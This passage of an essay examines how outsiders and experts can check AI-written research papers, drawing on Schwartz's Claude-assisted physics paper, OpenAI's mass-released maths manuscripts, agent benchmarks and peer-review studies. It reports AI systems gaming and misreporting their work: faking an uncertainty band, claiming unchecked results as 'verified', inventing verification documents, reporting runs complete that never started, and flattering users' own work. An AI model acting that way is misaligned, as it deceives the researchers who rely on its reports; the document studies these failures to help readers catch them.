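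An outsider usually can't tell a side remark from the lemma that everything depends on. Numbering the results helps somewhat, since a reader can search for "Lemma 3" and count later references to it. But the search misses anything the author relied on without mentioning, such as an assumption that every specialist makes.

### A professional-looking draft in three days

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, ran into nearly all of these problems when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research paper in December 2025. He describes the experiment in *Vibe physics* (2026), an essay that Anthropic published. His rules allowed him to give Claude written instructions and pass on work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. He could not edit files or supply his own calculations.

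The paper was about the debris that flies out when electrons and positrons collide. A number called the C-parameter describes the debris's shape, and experimenters have measured its distribution very precisely. The usual approximations break down at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student because he was confident he could solve it himself and so check every step. He asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed.

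Schwartz then had the three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude worked through them one at a time. At one point it said it was ready for the next stage after finishing seven of a stage's 14 tasks. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written 20 pages with equations, plots and references. Before Schwartz read the draft properly, it looked professional to him, and the plots matched what he expected.

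Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. When Schwartz asked after a couple of days of corrections, it could find no more mistakes. It also made a plot that looked excellent, with an uncertainty band, the strip around a curve that shows how far off the prediction might be. Schwartz had asked for the band to cover three sources of uncertainty, called hard, jet and soft, but Claude dropped the hard variations because it judged them too large, then smoothed the curve.

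The worst error was at the start, in the factorization formula, which splits a prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately. The whole paper followed from this formula, but Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without modifying it. A reader could have confirmed for pages that one equation followed from another without getting any closer to the error. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the problem at once. He needed hours to verify where the error was, then told Claude in two sentences what to do about it. Claude derived the missing piece and redid the calculations.

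Claude's assurances were of little use to him because it said it had "verified" results that it had not checked. When he asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to the expected simpler ones, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. The draft also stated, without derivation, that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter linearly. When Claude derived the relation from scratch, the result was quadratic. The difference is large for small quantities, since the square of a hundredth is a ten-thousandth.

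Schwartz also had Claude write out its calculations in much more detail than the paper needed, and gave them to GPT and Gemini to check. The models caught some of each other's errors, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. But he still found a few places where all three had missed terms. None seemed able to correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing infinities from such calculations, and they could not resolve a stray log(4π). Three checkers that each miss an error 30 percent of the time will all miss it about 3 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but extra checkers don't help catch errors caused by a gap in knowledge that all three share.

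Standard cross-checks in the field exposed many of the other faults. A new formula should reproduce the older, simpler results in the cases where those hold, and a prediction should not depend on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce in the calculation. Both checks revealed bugs in the equations or the code. A cross-check tests many steps at once, so it is more likely to catch an error than sampling ten steps out of 60. Claude did not know which checks to run, but once Schwartz named them, it needed about five minutes for each.

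A cross-check can also pass without showing that the work is correct. Claude once simplified its code until the new prediction was just a known result multiplied by a correction factor. Setting the factor to 1 gave the known result, as it should, but it would have done so no matter what physics the factor contained.

Schwartz's paper came out on 5 January 2026, after about two weeks of work and 110 drafts. He estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI. He vouches for the paper's correctness and considers it a valuable contribution, with a new factorization theorem and predictions that physicists can test against data. The final plot looks similar to the one with the faked uncertainty band.

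This was one project, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The project is still unusually informative because the person judging the draft knew the subject well enough to have written the paper himself.

### What an outsider could have noticed

A reader who knew no physics could have spotted some of the faults. Claude had finished only seven of 14 tasks, and the draft contained repetitions and what Schwartz calls "zombie sections", passages that Claude had forgotten about. Claude often found formulas in the paper that did not match its own notes, and an outsider with access to the notes could have compared the symbols. The same reader could have searched the paper for the coefficients in a verification document and found that they were missing.

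Certain phrases can also be a clue to a hidden error. Schwartz eventually told Claude never to skip steps with phrases like "this becomes" or "for consistency". An outsider can search for these phrases, although physicists also use them to skip steps that are routine.

The uncertainty band is a borderline case. Schwartz had asked for three sources of uncertainty, and someone who had read his instructions and could follow the plotting code might have noticed that it included only two. The plot alone would have shown them a neat band around a smooth curve.

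An outsider almost certainly could not have found the errors in the central formula and the linear relation, or the terms that all three models missed. If an outsider had reported every fault they could see and Claude had fixed them all, the draft would have become shorter and more consistent, but its central formula would still have been wrong. The leftover sections were still worth noticing because they suggest that nobody has read the document carefully from beginning to end, in which case nobody is likely to have checked the difficult steps either.

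### One wrong sign in three papers

When papers build on each other, one error can undermine several of them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of results. Nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a computer-checkable version could have issues. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with such a version, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena.

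The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had such code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that all three failed because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

A plus in place of a minus can do this much damage because proofs often need two quantities to cancel exactly. If an argument needs 7 − 7 = 0 and the correct sign turns out to be a plus, the result is 14, and the next step, which needed a zero, fails. The real manuscripts were far more abstract. One is titled *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, and very few people could check it for a wrong sign. The two dependent manuscripts were harder still to check, because the mistake that made each one fail was in a different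 document.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a correction to one outdated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The outdated citation probably mattered little. A repair to a proof means that the published argument had a gap that the company thought it could close. Correcting a statement can be more serious for readers, because someone may already have used the original theorem.

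An OpenAI spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, and said the company withdraws papers it cannot fix. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also treats the 14 repairs as normal for frontier mathematics.

The withdrawn manuscripts make up 0.4 percent of the release, or 2.4 percent with the revised ones included. These figures reflect only the faults found within a few days, when hardly anyone could have worked through more than a small part of the material, so neither should be treated as the error rate.

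Other manuscripts in the release also depend on each other. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about an 86 percent chance of holding. A reader who studied only the 62 pages could not see the added risk from the other two manuscripts.

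Checking can also be more efficient when papers depend on one another. Four other papers in the release cite a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function. Confirming its result strengthens the case for the other four, so it is a good place for a mathematician with limited time to start.

### Sensible sentences that do not add up

Unlike a wrong sign, which is in one place, an error in a long document can lie in how distant passages fit together, even if no sentence looks wrong by itself. A paper with 60 statements has 1,770 pairs that might contradict each other, and a paper twice as long has 7,140. Someone reading from start to finish mostly compares each statement with the few just before it.

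Comparing every pair of statements would not always reveal an error. Suppose the concrete paper describes an experiment on twelve steel bars, says the researchers treated half of them, and later gives an average for the seven treated bars. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three cannot all be true.

The way a model handles a long project makes conflicts between sections likely. Schwartz found that Claude worked better with material it could look up than with material it had to keep in its context, the text a model can take into account at one time. So he had it write a summary of each task and read that summary before starting the next one. This helped a great deal, but a section can agree with the summary it was written from and still conflict with a section written from another summary.

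One result is that notation shifts. When a paper's conventions differed from those in textbooks, Claude kept returning to the textbook versions, even after Schwartz had made it write down the right ones. Suppose the concrete paper first uses *d* for the salt as a percentage of the cement's weight, and ten pages later uses it for the salt as a percentage of the whole concrete's weight. If cement makes up a seventh of the concrete, a dose of 2 percent on the first scale is about 0.3 percent on the second, and an equation carried from one section to the other is wrong by a factor of seven. An outsider who checks each section separately will find nothing wrong, because both are reasonable ways to measure a dose.

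Leftover sections appear when researchers change their work without updating all of the text. For example, they may replace a set of twenty bars with a better set of twelve but keep a paragraph on page 14 that explains a pattern in the original twenty or quotes a number from the earlier run. The paragraph made sense when its author wrote it, and it still reads well.

Conclusions can also grow stronger in small steps. This could have happened in the summary of the concrete paper, which turned 30 percent less rust over one winter into "prevents corrosion". The discussion might refer to "a reduction of nearly a third", omitting the time period, and the next section might say that the salt "protects steel". Each version is a fairly natural paraphrase of the one before, so a reader who compares only neighbouring passages may accept every change.

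Readers outside a field can find it hard to tell incoherent writing from difficult writing. The mathematician Melissa Lee, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the OpenAI manuscripts because it solved one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", though the proof may still be correct.

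A better test for an outsider is to choose one quantity and follow it through the whole document. In the concrete paper, a reader could check that the dose has the same number, unit and definition everywhere it appears, then do the same for the number of bars. This takes less time than a close reading of the whole text, and it compares passages that may be 20 pages apart. It would probably have exposed some of the shifting notation in Schwartz's draft, but not the error in the central formula, because the formula could have been wrong in the same way on every page.

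## What domain experts find in AI-written papers, and what they miss

Domain experts can catch errors that outsiders cannot, so their reviews are the best evidence of how good AI-written papers are. Since early 2025 several groups have collected such reviews, and most of the papers did badly. The reviews should still be read with some caution, because experts overlook a good deal and are too few to read more than a small part of what AI systems write.

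### Fifteen follow-ups by nine agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues published one of the strictest tests, *Into the Unknown*, in October 2026. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to choose papers of their own and propose follow-up studies that nobody had published. The scientists proposed 15 directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, all of which an agent could pursue with code alone. One was to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also said what a paper would have to achieve for them to count it as a success.

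An AI agent used these answers to draft instructions and a rubric, a list of separate conditions for grading a text. The scientists reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. Some conditions concerned integrity, such as requiring every number in the paper to match the experiment logs. Others required complete files and records, and the rest set the scientific standard for the results.

The agents knew all the conditions in advance. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to improve their work. Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, but it fell short of the scientist's standard.

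| Agent's model | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
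| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, applied the conditions the scientists had set, so it graded its own papers along with the rest. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was less consistent. When each judge graded the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 percent of them the same overall grade every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 percent.

The text did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had never done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two papers presented a number as the result of a calculation when the agent had typed it into the code. Even an expert could have found few of these faults from the finished paper alone, because most of them show up only in a comparison with the code and logs.

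None of the 135 papers met every condition, but that doesn't mean they were all worthless. A single unmet condition was enough to fail a paper, and some conditions were about record-keeping, such as writing a timestamped plan before running the evaluation. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 papers. Many published papers by human scientists would probably fail on that too, but the study has no human-written follow-ups for comparison. With a pass mark of 90 percent for each group of conditions, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers would have passed on integrity, eight on completeness and four on the scientific standard. Six of the nine agents would still have had none pass on integrity.

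Lee and colleagues checked the AI judge by asking researchers to read follow-ups to their own papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without telling them which agent had written which. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' verdicts on whether the papers had achieved the goal of the direction. It did much worse on scientific quality and impact. The experts made 73 criticisms, and the study's percentages imply that the automated grading matched only 35 of them. For example, one expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, while the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive.

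The researchers also read the logs behind 64 of the papers, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based it on the schedule instead of the original plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. When different agents worked on the same direction, the ones that took longer tended to meet fewer conditions.

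### Papers under human review

In other studies, people reviewed the papers. In March and April 2026, the company Analemma had volunteers review papers by FARS, its automated research system. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system chose its own topics within AI research and wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Fifty-five reviewers, from a pool of mostly doctoral students, wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers.

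Reviewers rated the papers on the ten-point scale of a major machine-learning conference, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, two reached the threshold. On separate four-point scales, the papers scored 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, so a reader who judged them by their writing would have overrated them.

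The reviewers could also open each paper's code, logs and raw results, and Analemma told them to look for eight kinds of integrity problem. They flagged 39 of the 140 papers, or 28 percent. Twenty-one reviews described fabricated or unverifiable results, and 16 described invented citations. A far higher share, 84 percent, failed in *Into the Unknown*, but there an AI judge checked every paper against a tailored list of conditions, while Analemma's volunteers each had several papers and reported what they noticed. The 28 percent is therefore probably an underestimate. Two of the named reviewers had helped to build FARS, so the panel was not fully independent. Three quarters of the reviews disclosed some use of a language model, mostly for summarising and polishing.

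*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) covers only two AI-written papers, but their reviewers were exceptionally well qualified. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers on AI gave their research questions to an agent and then graded what it wrote. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has drifted from what the model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments.

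Both verdicts were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, an author of the persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, an author of the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. An outsider could in principle notice this leap in reasoning, but Nguyen also found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the paper.

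The reviewers were impressed by the agents' surveys of earlier research and their ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own. One minor result in the persona paper was potentially interesting: a model trained only on the style of misaligned answers did not misbehave more broadly. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but this did not happen. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same research failures.

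Kirgis and colleagues also checked the agents' code and logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents tended to give up attractive claims and report negative findings. Yet papers by the same model, Opus 4.8, failed on integrity 15 times out of 15 in Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown*. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues counted mismatches between a paper and its code whatever the motive, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made the conclusion more compelling.

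The two reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged its work more harshly than an outside reviewer would. Two papers are also weak evidence about other kinds of research.

### Accurate details, weaker conclusions

A reader who knows a paper is faulty may still want to know which parts to trust. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, November 2025) provides some evidence on this. It describes a research agent of the same name, made by Edison Scientific, that takes a data set and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either a publication or analysis code.

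The company behind Kosmos asked scientists to assess 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They found support for 79.4 percent of the statements overall. The share was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis, 82.1 percent for statements from the literature, and 57.9 percent for statements that combined the two into an interpretation.

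These percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements, 23 of 28, and 11 of 19. Nineteen is a small sample, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 36 to 77 percent for the true rate for interpretations. Still, summaries usually present the interpretations, and an outsider is likely to remember them best. The average of 79.4 percent may therefore overstate the reliability of the part of a report that matters most to such a reader.

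In one of the company's own examples, Kosmos got the numbers right but drew a conclusion that its data could not support. It analysed data from mice whose brains had been cooled to protect them from injury. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical to those of a human team whose study was still unpublished, and it reached the same conclusion, that the cooled brain recycles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brain was making new nucleotides. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that settling the question would take measurements of how fast the brain produces and uses these substances.

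### A published test of the wrong property

A physics paper from late 2025 passed peer review with a related fault. It is about whether quantum mechanics can be changed in a particular way without contradicting relativity. The equations of ordinary quantum mechanics are linear, so the future of a system in a combination of two states is found by adding up what each state would do alone. Some physicists have explored nonlinear versions, in which the rule for how a state changes depends on the state itself.

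The physicist Steve Hsu examined these versions in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), published in Physics Letters B. He announced that the main idea had come from GPT-5, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped publicise it.

The idea starts from the fact that relativity has no universal "now". Physicists can slice space and time into successive moments in many ways, and a theory that respects relativity must give the same result for all of them. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation follows a quantum state from slice to slice. In an ordinary theory the choice of slices makes no difference as long as

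H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x) = 0

for any two points x and y that are too far apart for light to travel between them. H(x) describes the energy at point x and determines how the state changes there, so the condition means that the order of the two changes doesn't matter. GPT-5 proposed extending this condition to nonlinear theories and using it as a test of whether they respect relativity. Hsu concluded that making the law depend on the state breaks the condition.

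The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim responded in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). His first objection was that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown that nonlinear quantum mechanics would allow signals faster than light. Their argument uses two entangled particles, one held by Alice and the other by Bob, whose measurement results are correlated at any distance. Alice's choice of measurement determines which set of states Bob's particle might be in. Under linear equations, all these sets give Bob the same statistics, so he learns nothing about her choice. Nonlinear equations can change one set differently from another, and Bob could then tell at once which measurement Alice had chosen.

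On 7 December 2025 Oppenheim added a more serious objection, which he set out formally in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GPT-5's condition tests whether a theory is local, meaning that its energy is a sum of pieces that each belong to one point in space. Linearity is a separate property. A local but nonlinear theory passes the test, even though entanglement would still let people send signals faster than light, and a nonlocal, nonlinear theory fails only because it is nonlocal. The test is therefore irrelevant to the problem that the paper claims to solve.

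David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran have proposed a nonlinear theory that they believe escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument. Oppenheim also thought that a closer analysis of this theory might have been useful, but that the paper only hinted at one and that its methods couldn't assess the claimed escape anyway.

Hsu replied in a comment under the post, asking whether Oppenheim thought that Kaplan and Rajendran's model escaped the older argument. He wrote that the model fails the paper's conditions, which may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He accepted that the older results make nonlinearity very hard to include, but wrote that other physicists are still proposing such models and that real impossibility proofs are notoriously rare in physics. According to Oppenheim, though, failing the conditions shows only that a model is nonlocal. Hsu did not address that point in his comment, which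 he may have written before Oppenheim raised it.

A separate *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) also rejects the paper's central claim. It argues that the nonlinear equation does satisfy the slicing condition, although the theory still loses causality. The two critiques differ in detail, but according to both, the condition fails to detect the real problem with nonlinear theories.

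Several experts had missed the fault. Hsu states in the acknowledgements that he checked every aspect of the paper, and the journal accepted it. Even Oppenheim at first had no reason to doubt the mathematics and thought the paper was merely unnecessary. He found the deeper problem when he looked more closely, and he notes that the test looks reasonable at first glance. An outsider would have had almost no chance of spotting the problem, since the individual calculations may well be correct.

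The acknowledgements also describe AI as being used mainly to check results, format the paper and explore related work. Hsu explained GPT-5's larger role in a companion article, so anyone who read only the published paper would not have known that its main idea came from a model. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* found the omission surprising. Other commenters disagreed about whether Woit was too harsh in calling the paper "nonsense".

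### Two proofs that held up

Experts have also confirmed major AI-written work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Proving that the theory exists is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

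In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it takes people who know the field to decide whether it answers the question physicists had in mind and to recognise whose ideas the proof uses.

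The second case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence proved in early November 2026. The theorem is that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day.

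This proof also has a computer-checked version. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Their understanding adds something a computer check doesn't, because they can explain the proof to others and reuse its ideas.

These successes are compatible with the poor results elsewhere. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had to run experiments and report them faithfully, whereas a proof needs no experiments and a computer can check its steps. Both theorems also answered questions that mathematicians or physicists had already stated precisely, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had chosen a sensible question. But two famous cases don't show how often AI-written proofs survive expert reading, and few ordinary results will be checked by a committee of five.

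### What reviewers overlook

Medical journals have measured how much reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found an average of two of the eight. Ten percent found four or more, and 16 percent found none.

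Schroter and colleagues (2008) reported a larger experiment in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper and about three in the last, and training made little difference.

Reviewers in Schroter's study found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, or 29 percent, almost the same rate as the weak reader imagined in the section on long documents. Two reviewers whose findings were independent would together find about half of the errors. In practice, two reviewers find fewer than that because they tend to notice the same ones. Schroter's reviewers most often noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments, which is a standard check in a medical trial.

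A reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding every error, since one serious fault is enough to reject a paper. In Schroter's study, the reviewers who recommended rejection had found more errors than the others. An expert's rejection that identifies a specific fault is therefore usually stronger evidence than an approval. The FARS reviewers seem to have felt this too. Tang and colleagues report that the reviewers' confidence averaged 4.3 out of 5 when they gave a paper the lowest rating and 3.5 when they gave it a 6.

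Both planted-error studies used human-written medical papers, and reviewers may do better or worse with the errors that AI systems make. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how far experts agree about AI-written work. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, each of whom read two AI-written research reports and chose the better one. Five people judged each of the ten pairs, and two people who judged the same pair agreed 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

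A simple model shows what 58 percent could mean. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58

which gives p = 0.7. One expert would then pick the better report 70 percent of the time, and the majority of five would do so about 84 percent of the time. The model assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If some of the reports were about equally good, the experts may have been more reliable than this suggests, because in those cases there was no right answer to agree on.

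Experts disagree about human-written papers too. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. In the FARS reviews, about a quarter of the papers with more than one reviewer had ratings at least four points apart on the ten-point scale. Such disagreements don't always mean that someone missed an error, because two reviewers can see the same fault and differ on how much it matters.

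The errors experts find also depend on what they look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers questioned an AI system about papers they had written themselves. All ten noticed without prompting that the system had misinterpreted their work, but only one set out to check whether the citations in its answers were correct. Another found a false citation by chance, after noticing a mistake in their own name.

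The researchers then gave the experts a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. By the study's count, one expert had identified made-up citation details before seeing the checklist, and eight did so while using it. Some of that increase may come from taking a second look, and the experts found the checklist tiring. The system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, so the study is weak evidence of how often newer systems invent citations. It does show that people can know a paper as well as its author and still not check its references.

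Unacknowledged borrowing is similarly easy to overlook. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for similarities with existing work. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how original such ideas were. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. These documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching such copying.

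By comparison, only five of the 282 FARS reviews mentioned false claims of novelty. FARS may copy less, and the categories are not identical, but its reviewers also had to look for seven other integrity problems. Finding a borrowed idea requires knowing the original or searching for it, which can take longer than reading the paper.

### Too few readers

Careful review is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each review took an expert days. Analemma selected 88 reviewers from 583 applicants, but 33 of the 88 never submitted a review. FARS took about two and a half hours to produce each of the 166 papers. The volunteers chose which ones to read, and after three weeks 26 still had no reviewer.

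OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 put far more pressure on a much smaller group of readers. If two specialists spent a week on each manuscript, the reading would take about 30 years of full-time work in total. Although many people could share that work, few mathematicians can follow any given manuscript, and those who can have their own research to do.

Experts may also not want to read AI-written papers. In his *Blog posts from 2026*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila writes that a month after the release, most of the mathematicians he had talked to were "not particularly in a rush to read those papers". Many were annoyed with OpenAI, and some questioned whether mathematicians needed to decipher the manuscripts at all or should just move on.

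One manuscript claimed to settle a question Karagila is known for, whether the Partition Principle implies the Axiom of Choice. Roughly, the principle is that nobody can divide a set into more pieces than it has elements. The axiom lets mathematicians choose one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, but he announced that he would not send one to OpenAI's chief executive. He also said that he had not read the computer-checkable version of the proof and did not intend to.

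It is risky for an outsider to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that half of the manuscripts in a release are faulty, that a faulty one has a 10 percent chance of getting a careful expert reader within a month, and that such a reader has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault. After a month without complaints, the chance that a manuscript is sound has risen only from 50 to about 51 percent. If five such experts had independently read it and found nothing, the chance would be about 97 percent.

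## Asking other AI systems to review the text

Specialists are too few to read most AI-written papers, so a reader may turn to an AI reviewer, an AI system asked to find faults in a text or grade it. The best AI reviewers are now good at finding faults but worse at judging how good a paper is. An outsider still has to work out which of the reported faults are real.

### What goes in and what comes out

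The simplest way to get an AI review is to paste a paper into a chat window and ask whether it is correct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used a more thorough procedure. They gave each of three models the draft of a scientific paper along with its figures, supplementary files and computer code. The models could run programs and search the web, except for the publisher's site, where they might have found the human reviews. The researchers asked each model for up to five criticisms, based on the criteria that Nature's journals use. For each criticism, the model had to state the main point and quote supporting passages from the paper, the code or an outside source.

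One of the papers described a method for simulating how molecules move. The AI reviewer objected that a central calculation could break down when the method had stored several very similar molecular shapes. The reviewer quoted the line of code that did the calculation and a warning from the software's documentation, and reported that a small test had made the code fail. Someone who knows no chemistry could rerun that test, but could not say how often the problem would occur in practice.

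The number of criticisms the reader asks for also matters. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from five to fifteen for one model, GPT-5.4, it made 42 percent of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, up from 27 percent. By the same automated measure, its criticisms were no less reliable. A reader who asks only for the main problems may therefore miss real ones that a longer list would include.

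### How the request changes the answer

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) advises people who have come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made a scientific discovery. It recommends that they take the idea to a leading model they have not discussed it with, ideally from a new account, or at least with all memory and personalisation turned off. It also recommends that they decide, before seeing the answer, how much weight to give it.

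eggsyntax supplies a prompt to go with the document. It asks whether the project is scientifically valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is correct. It mentions that some people do interesting research with language models while others only believe they do, and asks which is the case here. The prompt never says whose work it is, because models often praise work that the user presents as their own.

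A reader has no pride of authorship but may still want a particular answer. A planner who has already ordered the rust-reducing salt from the example about concrete might ask a model to confirm that the paper supports using it. It would be better to attach the paper and ask what is wrong with the evidence, without mentioning the purchase.

eggsyntax acknowledges that the advice has limits. If a user takes a critical answer back to the original chatbot, it will probably give reasons to dismiss the criticism. The new model may do the same in a long discussion, once the user's hopes are clear. eggsyntax also recommends writing down a prediction in advance and testing it by experiment, but thinks an idea that passes both the model's review and the experiment still has a good chance of being wrong or not new. The post doesn't measure how often a fresh model gives the right verdict, and the models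 it recommends are more than a year old.

A commenter on the post objected that plenty of real science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and would rather ask whether the person knows the state of the art in the field. Another had found that one of the most productive things to ask a model for was related work. This suits outsiders well because the answer is a list of papers they can look up.

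### Forty-five scientists grade the criticisms

Most earlier studies of AI reviewers tested whether they gave papers the same scores as human reviewers. Two reviewers can give the same score for different reasons, so Kim and colleagues had experts assess each criticism separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, all from Nature and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest.

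The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated the importance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2. If it was at least slightly important, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They then picked the best and the weakest human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly important and well supported.

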